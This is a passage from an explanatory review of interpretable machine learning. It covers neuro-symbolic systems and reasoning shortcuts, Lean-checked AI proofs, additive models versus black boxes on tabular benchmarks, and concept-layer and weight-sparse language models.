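The limit here is computation, not a shortage of data. The symmetry penalty on molecules had a fixed sixfold overhead, but the overhead of exact reasoning can grow with every symbol added. Better algorithms have made much larger problems feasible, but only on a task that is simple arithmetic once the digits have been read.

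Jiao and colleagues also predicted missing links in a network of word meanings, with a readable proof for each prediction. Their system scored 0.834 out of a possible 1, so it kept up with RotatE, an ordinary method that produces no explanations and scored 0.833. But the system works by adjusting RotatE's scores, and a neural network chooses each step of the proof, so the proof accounts for only part of the prediction.

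### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network trained with a rule can learn the wrong symbols. If the labels showed only whether a sum was even or odd, a network could read every 2 as a 4 and every 4 as a 2 without ever getting an answer wrong. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The intermediate symbols would mislead anyone who read them, even though the rule and the answers are correct.

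*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scallop that probably identified some plants correctly from wrong descriptions of their leaves. Scallop classifies the edge, shape and texture of a leaf in a photograph, then follows a decision tree from a forestry database to identify the species. Its training labels gave only the species. The researchers took leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and a general model had got wrong, and asked ten people to judge Scallop's description of each one. They rejected its description of the edge 59% of the time and of the shape 60% of the time, and could not agree about the texture.

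The two systems disagreed on all of these leaves, so the percentages do not show how often Scallop is right for the wrong reason overall. They do show that a symbolic step does not guarantee a truthful explanation. The species may be predictable from features that the tree does not mention, and the network can learn to use those features to choose whichever labels lead to the right species. A person reading "finely serrated edge" would have no way of knowing that the label was chosen this way.

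### Prompting instead of training

Stein and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop training these networks from scratch. They propose keeping the program and using a foundation model, a large model pretrained on general data, to recognise the symbols, prompted with instructions and a few examples. They compared this approach with two trained neuro-symbolic systems, Scallop and ISED, on five tasks.

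| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model with the same kind of program |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Calculating a handwritten formula | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Working out family relationships from a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Answering CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Naming a plant from its leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

The trained systems still did better on three of the five tasks, but the gap narrowed with larger models. On CLEVR, versions of the Qwen model with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 25%, 65% and 90%. Slight noise in the images also hurt the prompted models less. On two tasks, it lowered the trained systems' accuracy by 21 and 11 percentage points, and the prompted models' accuracy by 6 points on both. Stein and colleagues think the trained networks had memorised quirks of their datasets.

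The case is weaker on CLEVR than it looks in the table. Mao and colleagues' trained system scored about 99% on it six years earlier, so Scallop's 75% looks like a weak baseline, though the two tests may not match exactly. The comparison also doesn't account for size, since a network that reads digits needs a tiny fraction of the computation of a 72-billion-parameter model. But the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and are well behind today's, so the remaining gaps may since have closed.

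*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) makes the case for trained symbols, emphasising learning from few examples and handling scenes more complex than those in training. Its evidence includes the concept learner's results from 2019, when no baseline had the general training of foundation models. Stein and colleagues would reply that pretraining now supplies much of what the small dataset could not. They accept exceptions, including devices too small to run a pretrained model and specialised fields that pretraining data barely cover. For those fields, they recommend fine-tuning a pretrained model.

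Both sides want to keep the programs. When Stein and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the family relationship questions without a program and let it reason in words, its accuracy fell further behind as the questions needed more steps, while its accuracy with a program stayed high. In these experiments, pretrained models replaced the learning of symbols, but exact calculation over the symbols remained useful. Stein and colleagues think the remaining difficulty is choosing the symbols and writing the program, which people did by hand for all five tasks.

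### Olympiad problems with and without formal language

In mathematics, general models have gone further and done without the program as well. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, still centred on a hand-built symbolic engine, which derived everything it could from the given facts about a figure. When the engine got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 14 for the engine alone.

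AlphaProof, announced that July, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs and receiving a reward when the checker accepted them. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

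A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The comparison was not controlled, because the contests differed and neither company disclosed how much computation it used. But removing the formal language did not prevent a higher score, and it removed the need to translate the problems.

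The company Harmonic reported that its formal system Aristotle had also solved five of the 2025 olympiad problems, with proofs checked in Lean. That one year's results support the idea that a strong learner can manage without formal structure, but not the idea that formal structure holds a learner back.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large body of mathematics written by an unreleased internal model. Olympiad judges can read six proofs, but this was far more than any panel could check quickly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection covering theoretical computer science, combinatorics and a few neighbouring fields, lists 188 papers. Some come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

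The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on 24 November, came with a Lean proof. The conjecture concerns the diameter of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that it is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, with six faces and three dimensions, has a diameter of three, which is exactly this limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, with a diameter about 5% above the limit.

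That left a weaker conjecture, that some polynomial in the two numbers always limits the diameter. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls organising an open online collaboration in 2010 that neither proved nor disproved it. OpenAI's model disproved it by constructing polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. The simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope in its textbook form. The result means that no version restricted to such moves can always be fast, though practical software uses other techniques.

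In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts writes that she had not looked at the proof, but "I see they have a Lean certificate so ...". Santos's counterexample was not formally verified until 2023, when Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023) checked it with Coq, another proof checker, in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*. Their program computed the polytope's corners and edges and measured its diameter. Nobody could do that for the new polytopes, because their dimension is too high. Huiberts, relying on an AI system's reading of the proof, puts the smallest in dimension 10^(10^19). The proof checker therefore has to verify the steps of the argument instead of computing the polytope.

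A proof checker such as Lean verifies only the statement it is given. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve some problems. If someone had defined "diameter" wrongly in Lean, the checker could have accepted a flawless proof of a different theorem. Papers can also claim more than the formal proof covers. OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture includes a Lean proof that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) points out that the accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many, which the central theorem accepted by Lean does not cover.

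### From the learner to the checker

The record in vision and mathematics suggests that researchers have been moving symbols out of the learned model. This makes sense because a missing operation or a false rule inside a model raises the lowest error it can reach, while an external checker does not limit what the model can propose.

A checker also becomes more useful as computation grows. By the formula from Rozanov and colleagues, a model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. The checker finds the correct proof, which somebody would otherwise have to pick out from hundreds of bad ones, so extra computation leads directly to more correct results. In Sutton's terms, a checker supports search and learning without adding human opinions about how to prove theorems.

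The move is far from complete. Stein and colleagues' programs still run inside the system and improve its answers, and AlphaGeometry's engine did more than half the work. Lean can also provide the reward during training, as it did in AlphaProof, though it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model was trained that way. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the company has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the model with a more symbolic system at equal compute.

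Mathematics is also unusually easy for programs to check. A finely serrated leaf has no formal definition that a program could test, and neither does most of what people ask language models about. In such fields, moving the symbols outside the neural network may leave nothing to check its answers against.

### Reading a proof and reading a network

The program in Yi and colleagues' system passes the test of intrinsic interpretability, because changing a step changes the answer. It explains how the system got from a list of objects to "no". A Lean proof explains why a theorem is true, whether a person wrote it or a computer produced it by chance. But it doesn't explain why the network tried that construction or what it might do on the next problem.

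This hardly matters for trust in the theorem, so a checker lets people safely use very large and opaque models to prove theorems. The checker is much less useful to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. A checked proof can also be hard to follow. Every step is open to inspection, so the proof is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but people may still need months to grasp its main idea. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results in linear programming.

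## Readable models for tables of data

A lender who doubts a prediction that a borrower will repay a loan has to examine the model that made it, because no proof checker can confirm the prediction. Loan files, hospital records and sales figures usually come as tables, with one row per case and one column per input. The generalized additive model from the pneumonia study was designed for data like this.

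### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose an additive model estimates the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The model has a curve for each input. It starts from a fixed value and adds the height of each curve at the applicant's value for that input. The heights in this example are made up.

| Term | Applicant's figures | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.0 |
| Income | $30,000 | +0.4 |
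| Missed payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years | −0.3 |
| Income and loan size together | $30,000 and $20,000 | +0.2 |

The heights add up to −0.8, and the formula 1/(1 + e^0.8) turns that into a 31% chance of default. If the curve for missed payments has a height of −0.5 at zero, the same applicant with no missed payments would have a total of −2.2 and a 10% chance of default. The last row is a pairwise term, like those in the pneumonia model. The model cannot represent any effect that depends on three inputs at once.

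Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) learn the curves with boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In popular versions such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, a tree can combine many inputs, which makes the sum of the trees hard to interpret. In an EBM, each tree for a curve uses only one input, so the trees for that input add up to a single curve.

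Neural additive models use a separate small network for each input's curve, typically with 6,401 parameters, so they become unwieldy with many inputs. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan instead train one network to produce 100 basic shapes and build every curve as a weighted mixture of them. Each extra input then adds only about 100 parameters. On a set of news articles with 146,016 possible words as inputs, sharing the shapes reduced the model from 984 million parameters to 18 million and made it 391 times as fast. The team could not complete training on this dataset with EBMs or separate networks.

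Sharing also made the curves more reliable. When Radenovic and colleagues trained each kind of model 100 times on California house prices, changing only the random starting point, the shared-shape curves varied about a fifth as much as the others. But a model with 146,016 curves has too many for anyone to inspect, so it is decomposable but not simulatable.

### Why a simple model might be accurate enough

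Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful inputs. Once such data is carefully prepared, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models. She criticises a well-known chart from a DARPA research programme that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

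The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally needs complex methods. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was probably thinking of linear models and of decision trees from a 1984 program that did not optimise the tree as a whole. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman at the time that his own readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

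The theoretical case uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best, such as one percentage point. It has four premises:

1. Outcomes are noisy, so two borrowers with identical records may behave differently.
2. Noise leads models to fit chance patterns, which makes them worse on new cases than on their training data.
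3. Analysts who notice this choose a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best.
4. If many different models are nearly as good as the best, and each complex model has a simpler one close to it, a simple model is probably among them.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) support the first three premises with theorems and experiments in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. When they randomly changed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-best decision trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental. The fourth premise comes from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). It makes a simple model likely to exist, but finding it can be computationally hard.

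The best example of interpretable models keeping up is credit data from a FICO competition. The organisers expected that no interpretable model would be accurate, but *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports a single decision tree that matched the black boxes, with an AUC of 0.790. In their own tests on this dataset, Radenovic and colleagues' curve-based model reached an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.793 for XGBoost.

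### What changes with more rows, signal or inputs

Semenova and colleagues give a formula for the second premise. With high probability, the gap between a near-best model's error on new cases and its training error is at most

2K/(3n) + √(2σ²K/n)

where n is the number of rows, σ² measures how much the loss varies from case to case, and K grows slowly with the number of near-best models. Suppose there are 24 million such models, which makes K about 20 at 95% confidence, and they are wrong on a fifth of cases, which makes σ² equal to 0.16. The limit is then 9.3 percentage points with 1,000 rows but only 0.8 with 100,000. An analyst with 1,000 rows has a strong reason to choose a simpler model, while an analyst with 100,000 has much less. More rows therefore weaken the second and third premises.

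The extra rows give a complex model enough evidence to learn real combinations of inputs that an additive model leaves out. The noise remains, since borrowers still lose their jobs unexpectedly, and it limits how far ahead any model can get.

The first premise is weaker when the data contain a stronger signal. If a hospital adds a test that nearly settles the diagnosis, fewer models will be almost as accurate as the best one. In Semenova and colleagues' experiments, cleaner datasets had fewer near-best decision trees than noisy ones such as the COMPAS records.

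The fourth premise is less likely to hold as the number of inputs grows, because there are more combinations that a simple model may miss. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia model form 1,035 pairs, and 1,000 inputs form 499,500. Radenovic and colleagues report that pairwise terms were enough to match or beat black boxes on six of seven datasets. The exception they acknowledge is a dataset with 406,707 training rows and 54 inputs, where the task is to identify which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land. However, their model's error on California house prices was also 8% higher than XGBoost's.

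| Model | Accuracy on forest cover |
|---|---|
| One curve per input | 73.7% |
| With pairwise terms | 89.1% |
| With three-way terms | 96.3% |
| Ordinary neural network | 96.9% |

Three-way terms nearly close the gap, but Radenovic and colleagues consider them too hard to visualise to count as interpretable. Without them, the model has a higher error floor, because the constraint that keeps it interpretable is partly false. A large dataset does not always reveal such a floor, however. On a dataset of advertising clicks with 800,000 training rows, adding pairwise terms reduced the error rate only from 33.1% to 32.9%, so there was little pairwise interaction to model.

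### How additive models rank

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets with 748 to 150,000 rows. They rated the models by Elo, as in chess, treating each dataset as a contest. They also measured each model's improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than that model's error. These are the results after tuning and combining several versions of each model.

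| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | Additive | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear | Straight lines | 919 | 30.6% |

An EBM would beat LightGBM on only about one dataset in five. Judging by the improvability figures, though, its error is typically only 7% to 9% higher than that of the three leading models. For a yes-or-no outcome, the benchmark defines error as one minus AUC, so at the pneumonia model's AUC of 0.857, an 8% difference in error is about 0.01 in AUC. The gap between linear models and EBMs is much larger, which supports Rudin's point that linear models poorly represent interpretable models in general.

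### TabPFN and its successors

Since then, pretrained models have overtaken boosted trees on most tables of moderate size. One of these models, TabPFN from Prior Labs, is a transformer trained on artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. The first version handled 1,000 rows, and the 2026 versions handle a million.

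*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's own report, groups the TabArena results by number of training rows. The competing models in this table are tuned and combined as before.

| Model | Elo, 500–10,000 rows | Elo, 10,000–100,000 rows | Improvability, 500–10,000 rows | Improvability, 10,000–100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,796 | 2,293 | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| RealMLP | 1,455 | 1,608 | 15.8% | 10.8% |
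| LightGBM | 1,372 | 1,572 | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| CatBoost | 1,349 | 1,600 | 18.2% | 10.9% |

TabPFN-3.5's advantage over CatBoost in error is about the same on smaller and larger datasets. By a rough calculation from the improvability figures, CatBoost's error is 11% higher than TabPFN-3.5's on the smaller datasets and 10% higher on the larger ones. TabPFN-3.5's Elo lead still grows, from 447 points to 693. Elo is based on how often a model wins, and a model with a modest lead probably wins more consistently when larger test sets reduce the role of luck.

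These tables do not include EBMs. Combining the two comparisons suggests that an EBM's error is about 20% higher than TabPFN-3.5's, roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.857 and one of 0.88. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from different sets of comparison models. It may also overstate the usual gap, because tiny errors on a few nearly solved datasets can differ by large percentages.

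For tables above 100,000 rows, the best evidence comes from BeyondArena, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). Of its 142 datasets, 27 are that large, according to *TabAbax* (2026). Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still led on the large tables in June 2026, partly because two of the three pretrained models did not run on them and received the score of a basic random forest instead. TabPFN-3.5 substantially narrowed the gap in September, but tuned neural networks stayed ahead. Other pretrained models are now competitive too. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) places one called Kumo-Tabular first on the 103 BeyondArena datasets with random test splits.

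BeyondArena's original comparison included no EBM or other curve-based additive model, and TabArena has only two datasets above 100,000 rows, so it is still unclear whether the gap between additive models and black boxes usually widens on very large tables. The gap can be wide when three-way combinations matter, as in the forest cover data.

### How much the choice of model matters

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests testing for a large Rashomon set by trying several very different methods and seeing whether they perform alike. This test can be run on BeyondArena because *FTFM* (2026) lists the errors of five models on each classification dataset: three pretrained models, a conventional neural network and CatBoost. Four of the 98 datasets show how much the spread between the models' errors varies.

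| Dataset | Lowest error | Highest error | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers who leave | 0.1236 | 0.1290 | 1.04 |
| Bad customers | 0.2474 | 0.2609 | 1.05 |
| Amazon employees' access rights | 0.1134 | 0.1489 | 1.31 |
| Fake job adverts | 0.0047 | 0.0120 | 2.55 |

On the two customer datasets, the choice among these models hardly matters, so an additive model has a good chance of coming close to the best of them. The choice matters a lot for fake job adverts, where the outcome is almost fully predictable and one model has less than half the error of another.

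Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That now looks too strong. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan default, a typical noisy problem. Rudin's more modest claim, that the difference is often small, holds up better. Whether a lender should accept slightly lower accuracy from a readable model depends on the number of loans and on what the lender can correct by reading the model's curves.

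### Inputs that mean nothing alone

Additive models fail on photographs for a reason that more data cannot fix. Imagine an image of two pixels that contains an edge when one is dark and the other is light. If f and g are the curves for the two pixels, the scores of the two images with an edge add up to

[f(dark) + g(light)] + [f(light) + g(dark)]

The scores of the two images without an edge, one all dark and one all light, contain the same four terms as the scores of the two edge images, so both pairs have the same total. No choice of curves can therefore give both edge images higher scores than both plain ones. A pairwise term solves this problem, but a photograph 224 pixels on each side has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a chair depends on many pixels together. Moving the chair slightly also changes what each pixel shows.

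Words are a less extreme case. Radenovic and colleagues' curves identified the topic of the news articles almost as accurately as a neural network did (84.5% compared with 84.9%), because a word like "hockey" is informative by itself. But "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" contain the same words, so a model that only adds up a score for each word cannot tell them apart.

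Rudin did not intend her argument to apply to vision and language problems to the same extent. She points out that these problems have little noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. To classify birds, Radenovic and colleagues first use a conventional network with a concept layer that scores 278 named features, such as orange legs. Their curves show how those scores lead to a species, but not how the network recognised the features.

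## Language models built to be readable

In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced concept layers, like the one in the bird classifier, for image classification. Training penalises mistakes in both the concepts and the answer. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the final step in the original version was a weighted sum of the concept scores.

Language is harder, because no list of named concepts covers everything that determines the next word. In one recent project, Guide Labs, an AI company, adds a concept layer to an otherwise ordinary language model. In another, a team at OpenAI forces most of a network's connections to zero so that people can trace the rest.

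### How information leaks through a concept layer

Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry information beyond whether a concept is present. Suppose two bird species both have orange legs, and no concept on the list separates them. Training can lead the network to score "orange legs" as 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. A person reads both scores as a yes, while the final step uses the difference to pick the species. This improves accuracy, but "orange legs" is no longer the real reason for the prediction. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it resembles the reasoning shortcut behind Scallop's wrong descriptions of leaves.

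Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two steps separately and give the final step the correct concept labels instead of the network's own scores, so that it had no hidden code to learn. But correct labels aren't available once the model is in use, so the final step has to work with imperfect scores that it never saw in training. Later designs add unlabelled side channels, which make the network less likely to encode extra information in the named concepts.

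### Splitting a prediction into three parts

Guide Labs' largest model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Its concepts come from a pipeline called Atlas, in which a language model tagged 44 million passages and software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts, passage by passage.

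Because a language model wrote the concept names, the company asked people to rate them. The raters saw only the words typical of a concept and scored how well various names fit. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

In an ordinary language model, a stack of layers turns the text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final step multiplies the hidden state by a separate set of weights for each possible token. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Steerling's concept module sits just before this final step and writes the hidden state h as

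h = k + u + r

where k is the sum of the known concepts, which have names, and u is the sum of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, r, is whatever those two sums leave out. Each concept has its own learned direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and the module multiplies that direction by how active the concept is. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the logit of token y, with weights W, splits in the same way:

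logit(y) = k·W + u·W + r·W

Suppose the model is about to write the word "goal". The numbers here are invented.

| Part | Activity | Push towards "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: football | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept: news report | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 3.0 |
| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Logit | | | 5.7 |

Deleting the football term lowers the logit by exactly 1.8. The residual makes up any difference, so the split is always exact, even if the concepts are meaningless. How much the split explains depends on how large the known part is and how accurately its concepts are named.

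### How much the named concepts explain

On average, concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's logits and the residual for the rest, ignoring plus and minus signs. This figure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through the known concepts alone, which have names and can be read without further work. In the example, concepts contribute 5.0 of the 5.7, or 88%, and known concepts contribute 2.0 of that. The figure would still be 88% if the known concepts contributed only 0.2 and the unknown ones 4.8.

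The unknown share could be large. After the later stages of training, up to 128 unknown concepts can act on each token, compared with 32 known ones. Training also pushes the unknown part to reproduce everything in the hidden state that the known concepts don't cover. As it gets better at this, the combined share approaches 100% even if the known concepts explain no more than before. Learning what an unknown concept means requires post-hoc explanation, which involves studying the concept after training.

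An earlier version of the module, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed on only the known and unknown concepts. The paper reported that models with and without the module had almost the same accuracy throughout training, and it called interpretability a "fixed tax". The company's later experiments were less favourable. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter network, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%, a loss of nearly half the margin over guessing. The company kept the residual.

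The results may disagree because the later design compresses the unknown concepts to save memory. In a separate test, compression reduced the share of the logits passing through concepts from about 90% to 80%, so the compressed version depends more on the residual.

Another experiment shows how easily a concept's content can diverge from its name. For part of the training, the company replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, a softer form of Koh and colleagues' remedy. It then used a language model to judge how well the words that each concept promotes match its name. When correct labels continued to replace the scores half of the time, the match rose to about 3.7 out of 5. When the replacement was phased out early in training, the match leveled off near 2.6, although the network predicted text just as well. Leakage would produce this pattern, and accuracy alone would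 not reveal it.

Steering tests the names more directly. Researchers add a concept's direction to the hidden state and check whether the text turns to that subject. A judge model scored the concept's presence and the writing quality from 0 to 2. Without steering, randomly chosen concepts averaged 0.03. Steering the finished base model raised this to 1.25, but writing quality averaged only 1.06. The company also tested asking for the concept in the prompt, using an earlier checkpoint. This scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. The named directions clearly influence what the model writes, though prompting lowers writing quality less.

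### Is the price a fixed offset?

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, the company trained four families of models. Two were autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and two were diffusion models. One family of each kind had the module. This table gives the fitted scaling of loss with training compute. The third column is calculated from the exponents, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

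| Family | Loss exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 13% | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that readable models trail plain ones by a small, fixed amount at every scale. However, the difference it reports is in the exponents of the scaling curves, and curves with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. If those exponents are taken literally, the autoregressive concept models gain about 2.3% on the plain ones with every tenfold increase in compute and eventually have the lower loss. The restriction that makes them readable would then also make them learn faster.

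A more likely explanation is that the smallest concept models are unusually weak. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the concept module takes up much of the compute in a small network but very little in a large one. The compute shares in this table come from the paper's formula for operations per token.

| Network without the module | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of compute |
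|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 89% | 66% |
| 85 million | 55% | 34% |
| 400 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |

In Steerling-8B the module accounts for about 4% of the parameters. Because the module handicaps small models more than large ones, the loss falls faster with size than it otherwise would, a bias the paper acknowledges. The extra compute probably explains only part of the 0.010 difference in exponents. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests that the best networks have about 300 million parameters at the smallest budget and 1.6 billion at the largest. If so, the overhead would steepen the exponent by about 0.002. Small networks may also struggle to fit so many concepts into a short hidden state.

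The irreducible losses and the wide intervals also suggest that the fits are unreliable. A loss of 1.857 corresponds to choosing among about 6.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.193 to choosing among about 3.3. Both families learned from the same kind of text, so a module for reading predictions should not roughly halve that number. A curve that is too steep at small sizes can produce this result because it falls further before levelling off.

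The fits also cover a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes for its experiments. The budgets listed for the fits span a factor of 17 for the plain families and 31 for those with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so it tests how well the fits extrapolate. Its loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 predicted by the fit with an irreducible loss and the 2.25 predicted by a simple power law. Weak small models could have caused these errors by making the curves too steep, and differences in training data and methods could also have contributed.

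A diffusion model's measured scaling exponent depends on how the loss is estimated. Across four reasonable estimators, the exponent for the plain diffusion family ranged from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider range than the gap between the families with and without concepts. Two families can still be compared fairly using the same estimator, but small differences in slope should be given little weight.

The experiments show no sign that the penalty for interpretability grows quickly with compute. This is useful evidence against the common view, but it doesn't establish that the penalty is fixed. A cleaner test would give smaller networks shorter lists of concepts, so that the module took up the same share of compute at every size.

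### Steerling-8B and its peers

The company also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
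| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | — |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the six other base models' average of 57.8, close to the "within approximately 10%" that the company reports. After instruction training, it scores 26% below the average of the other five models.

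Neither gap shows how much performance the concept module sacrifices, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling-8B was trained on a carefully filtered dataset that did not exist when the oldest models it is compared with were trained, which probably helped it. But the company also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. It masked too much of the text late in training, which lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, and it included little mathematics or code. Training on another 150 billion tokens corrected much of this and raised the average score by 10 percentage points. Isolating the module's effect at this size would require training the same network on the same data without it.

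### Do larger models become easier to read?

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the opposite for models with its concept module. It tracks how accurately the module detects labelled concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, how much of the logit passes through concepts, and how well each concept's name matches the words that concept promotes. All four improved with compute. Larger networks mainly improved detection and reduced overlap, while more data mainly improved the match between names and words.

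The fits are loose. Compute alone explains 49–75% of the variation among the trained models. Fitting model size and data separately raises this to 62–94%, but the better fit doesn't always predict Steerling-8B more accurately.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share passing through concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match of names to words (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
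| Overlap of known and unknown (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The overlap between named and unnamed concepts was lower than the prediction from compute, but two and a half times what the fuller law predicted. Guide Labs's report that the overlap was better than predicted is therefore true only of the first prediction. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction training, even though that stage kept the penalty on overlap. So the separation depends on how training proceeds as well as on scale.

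Steerling-8B's concept detection loss of 0.002 is hard to judge, because a low loss is easy to get when nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten were present, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of only 0.0027. Ismail and colleagues measured detection with AUC instead and found that it stayed flat across model sizes.

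Even if all four trends continue, they apply only to the concept module. The company says it doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that produce the hidden state are as hard to understand as those of any other language model.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make those inner layers readable too. One reason the layers are hard to follow is superposition, which can make a single neuron take part in many unrelated computations. The team tried to discourage this by giving each neuron only a few connections.

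To enforce the limit, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and sets the others to zero. Training starts with all the weights, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls to the target over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A milder rule lets about a quarter of the signals inside the network be active at once.

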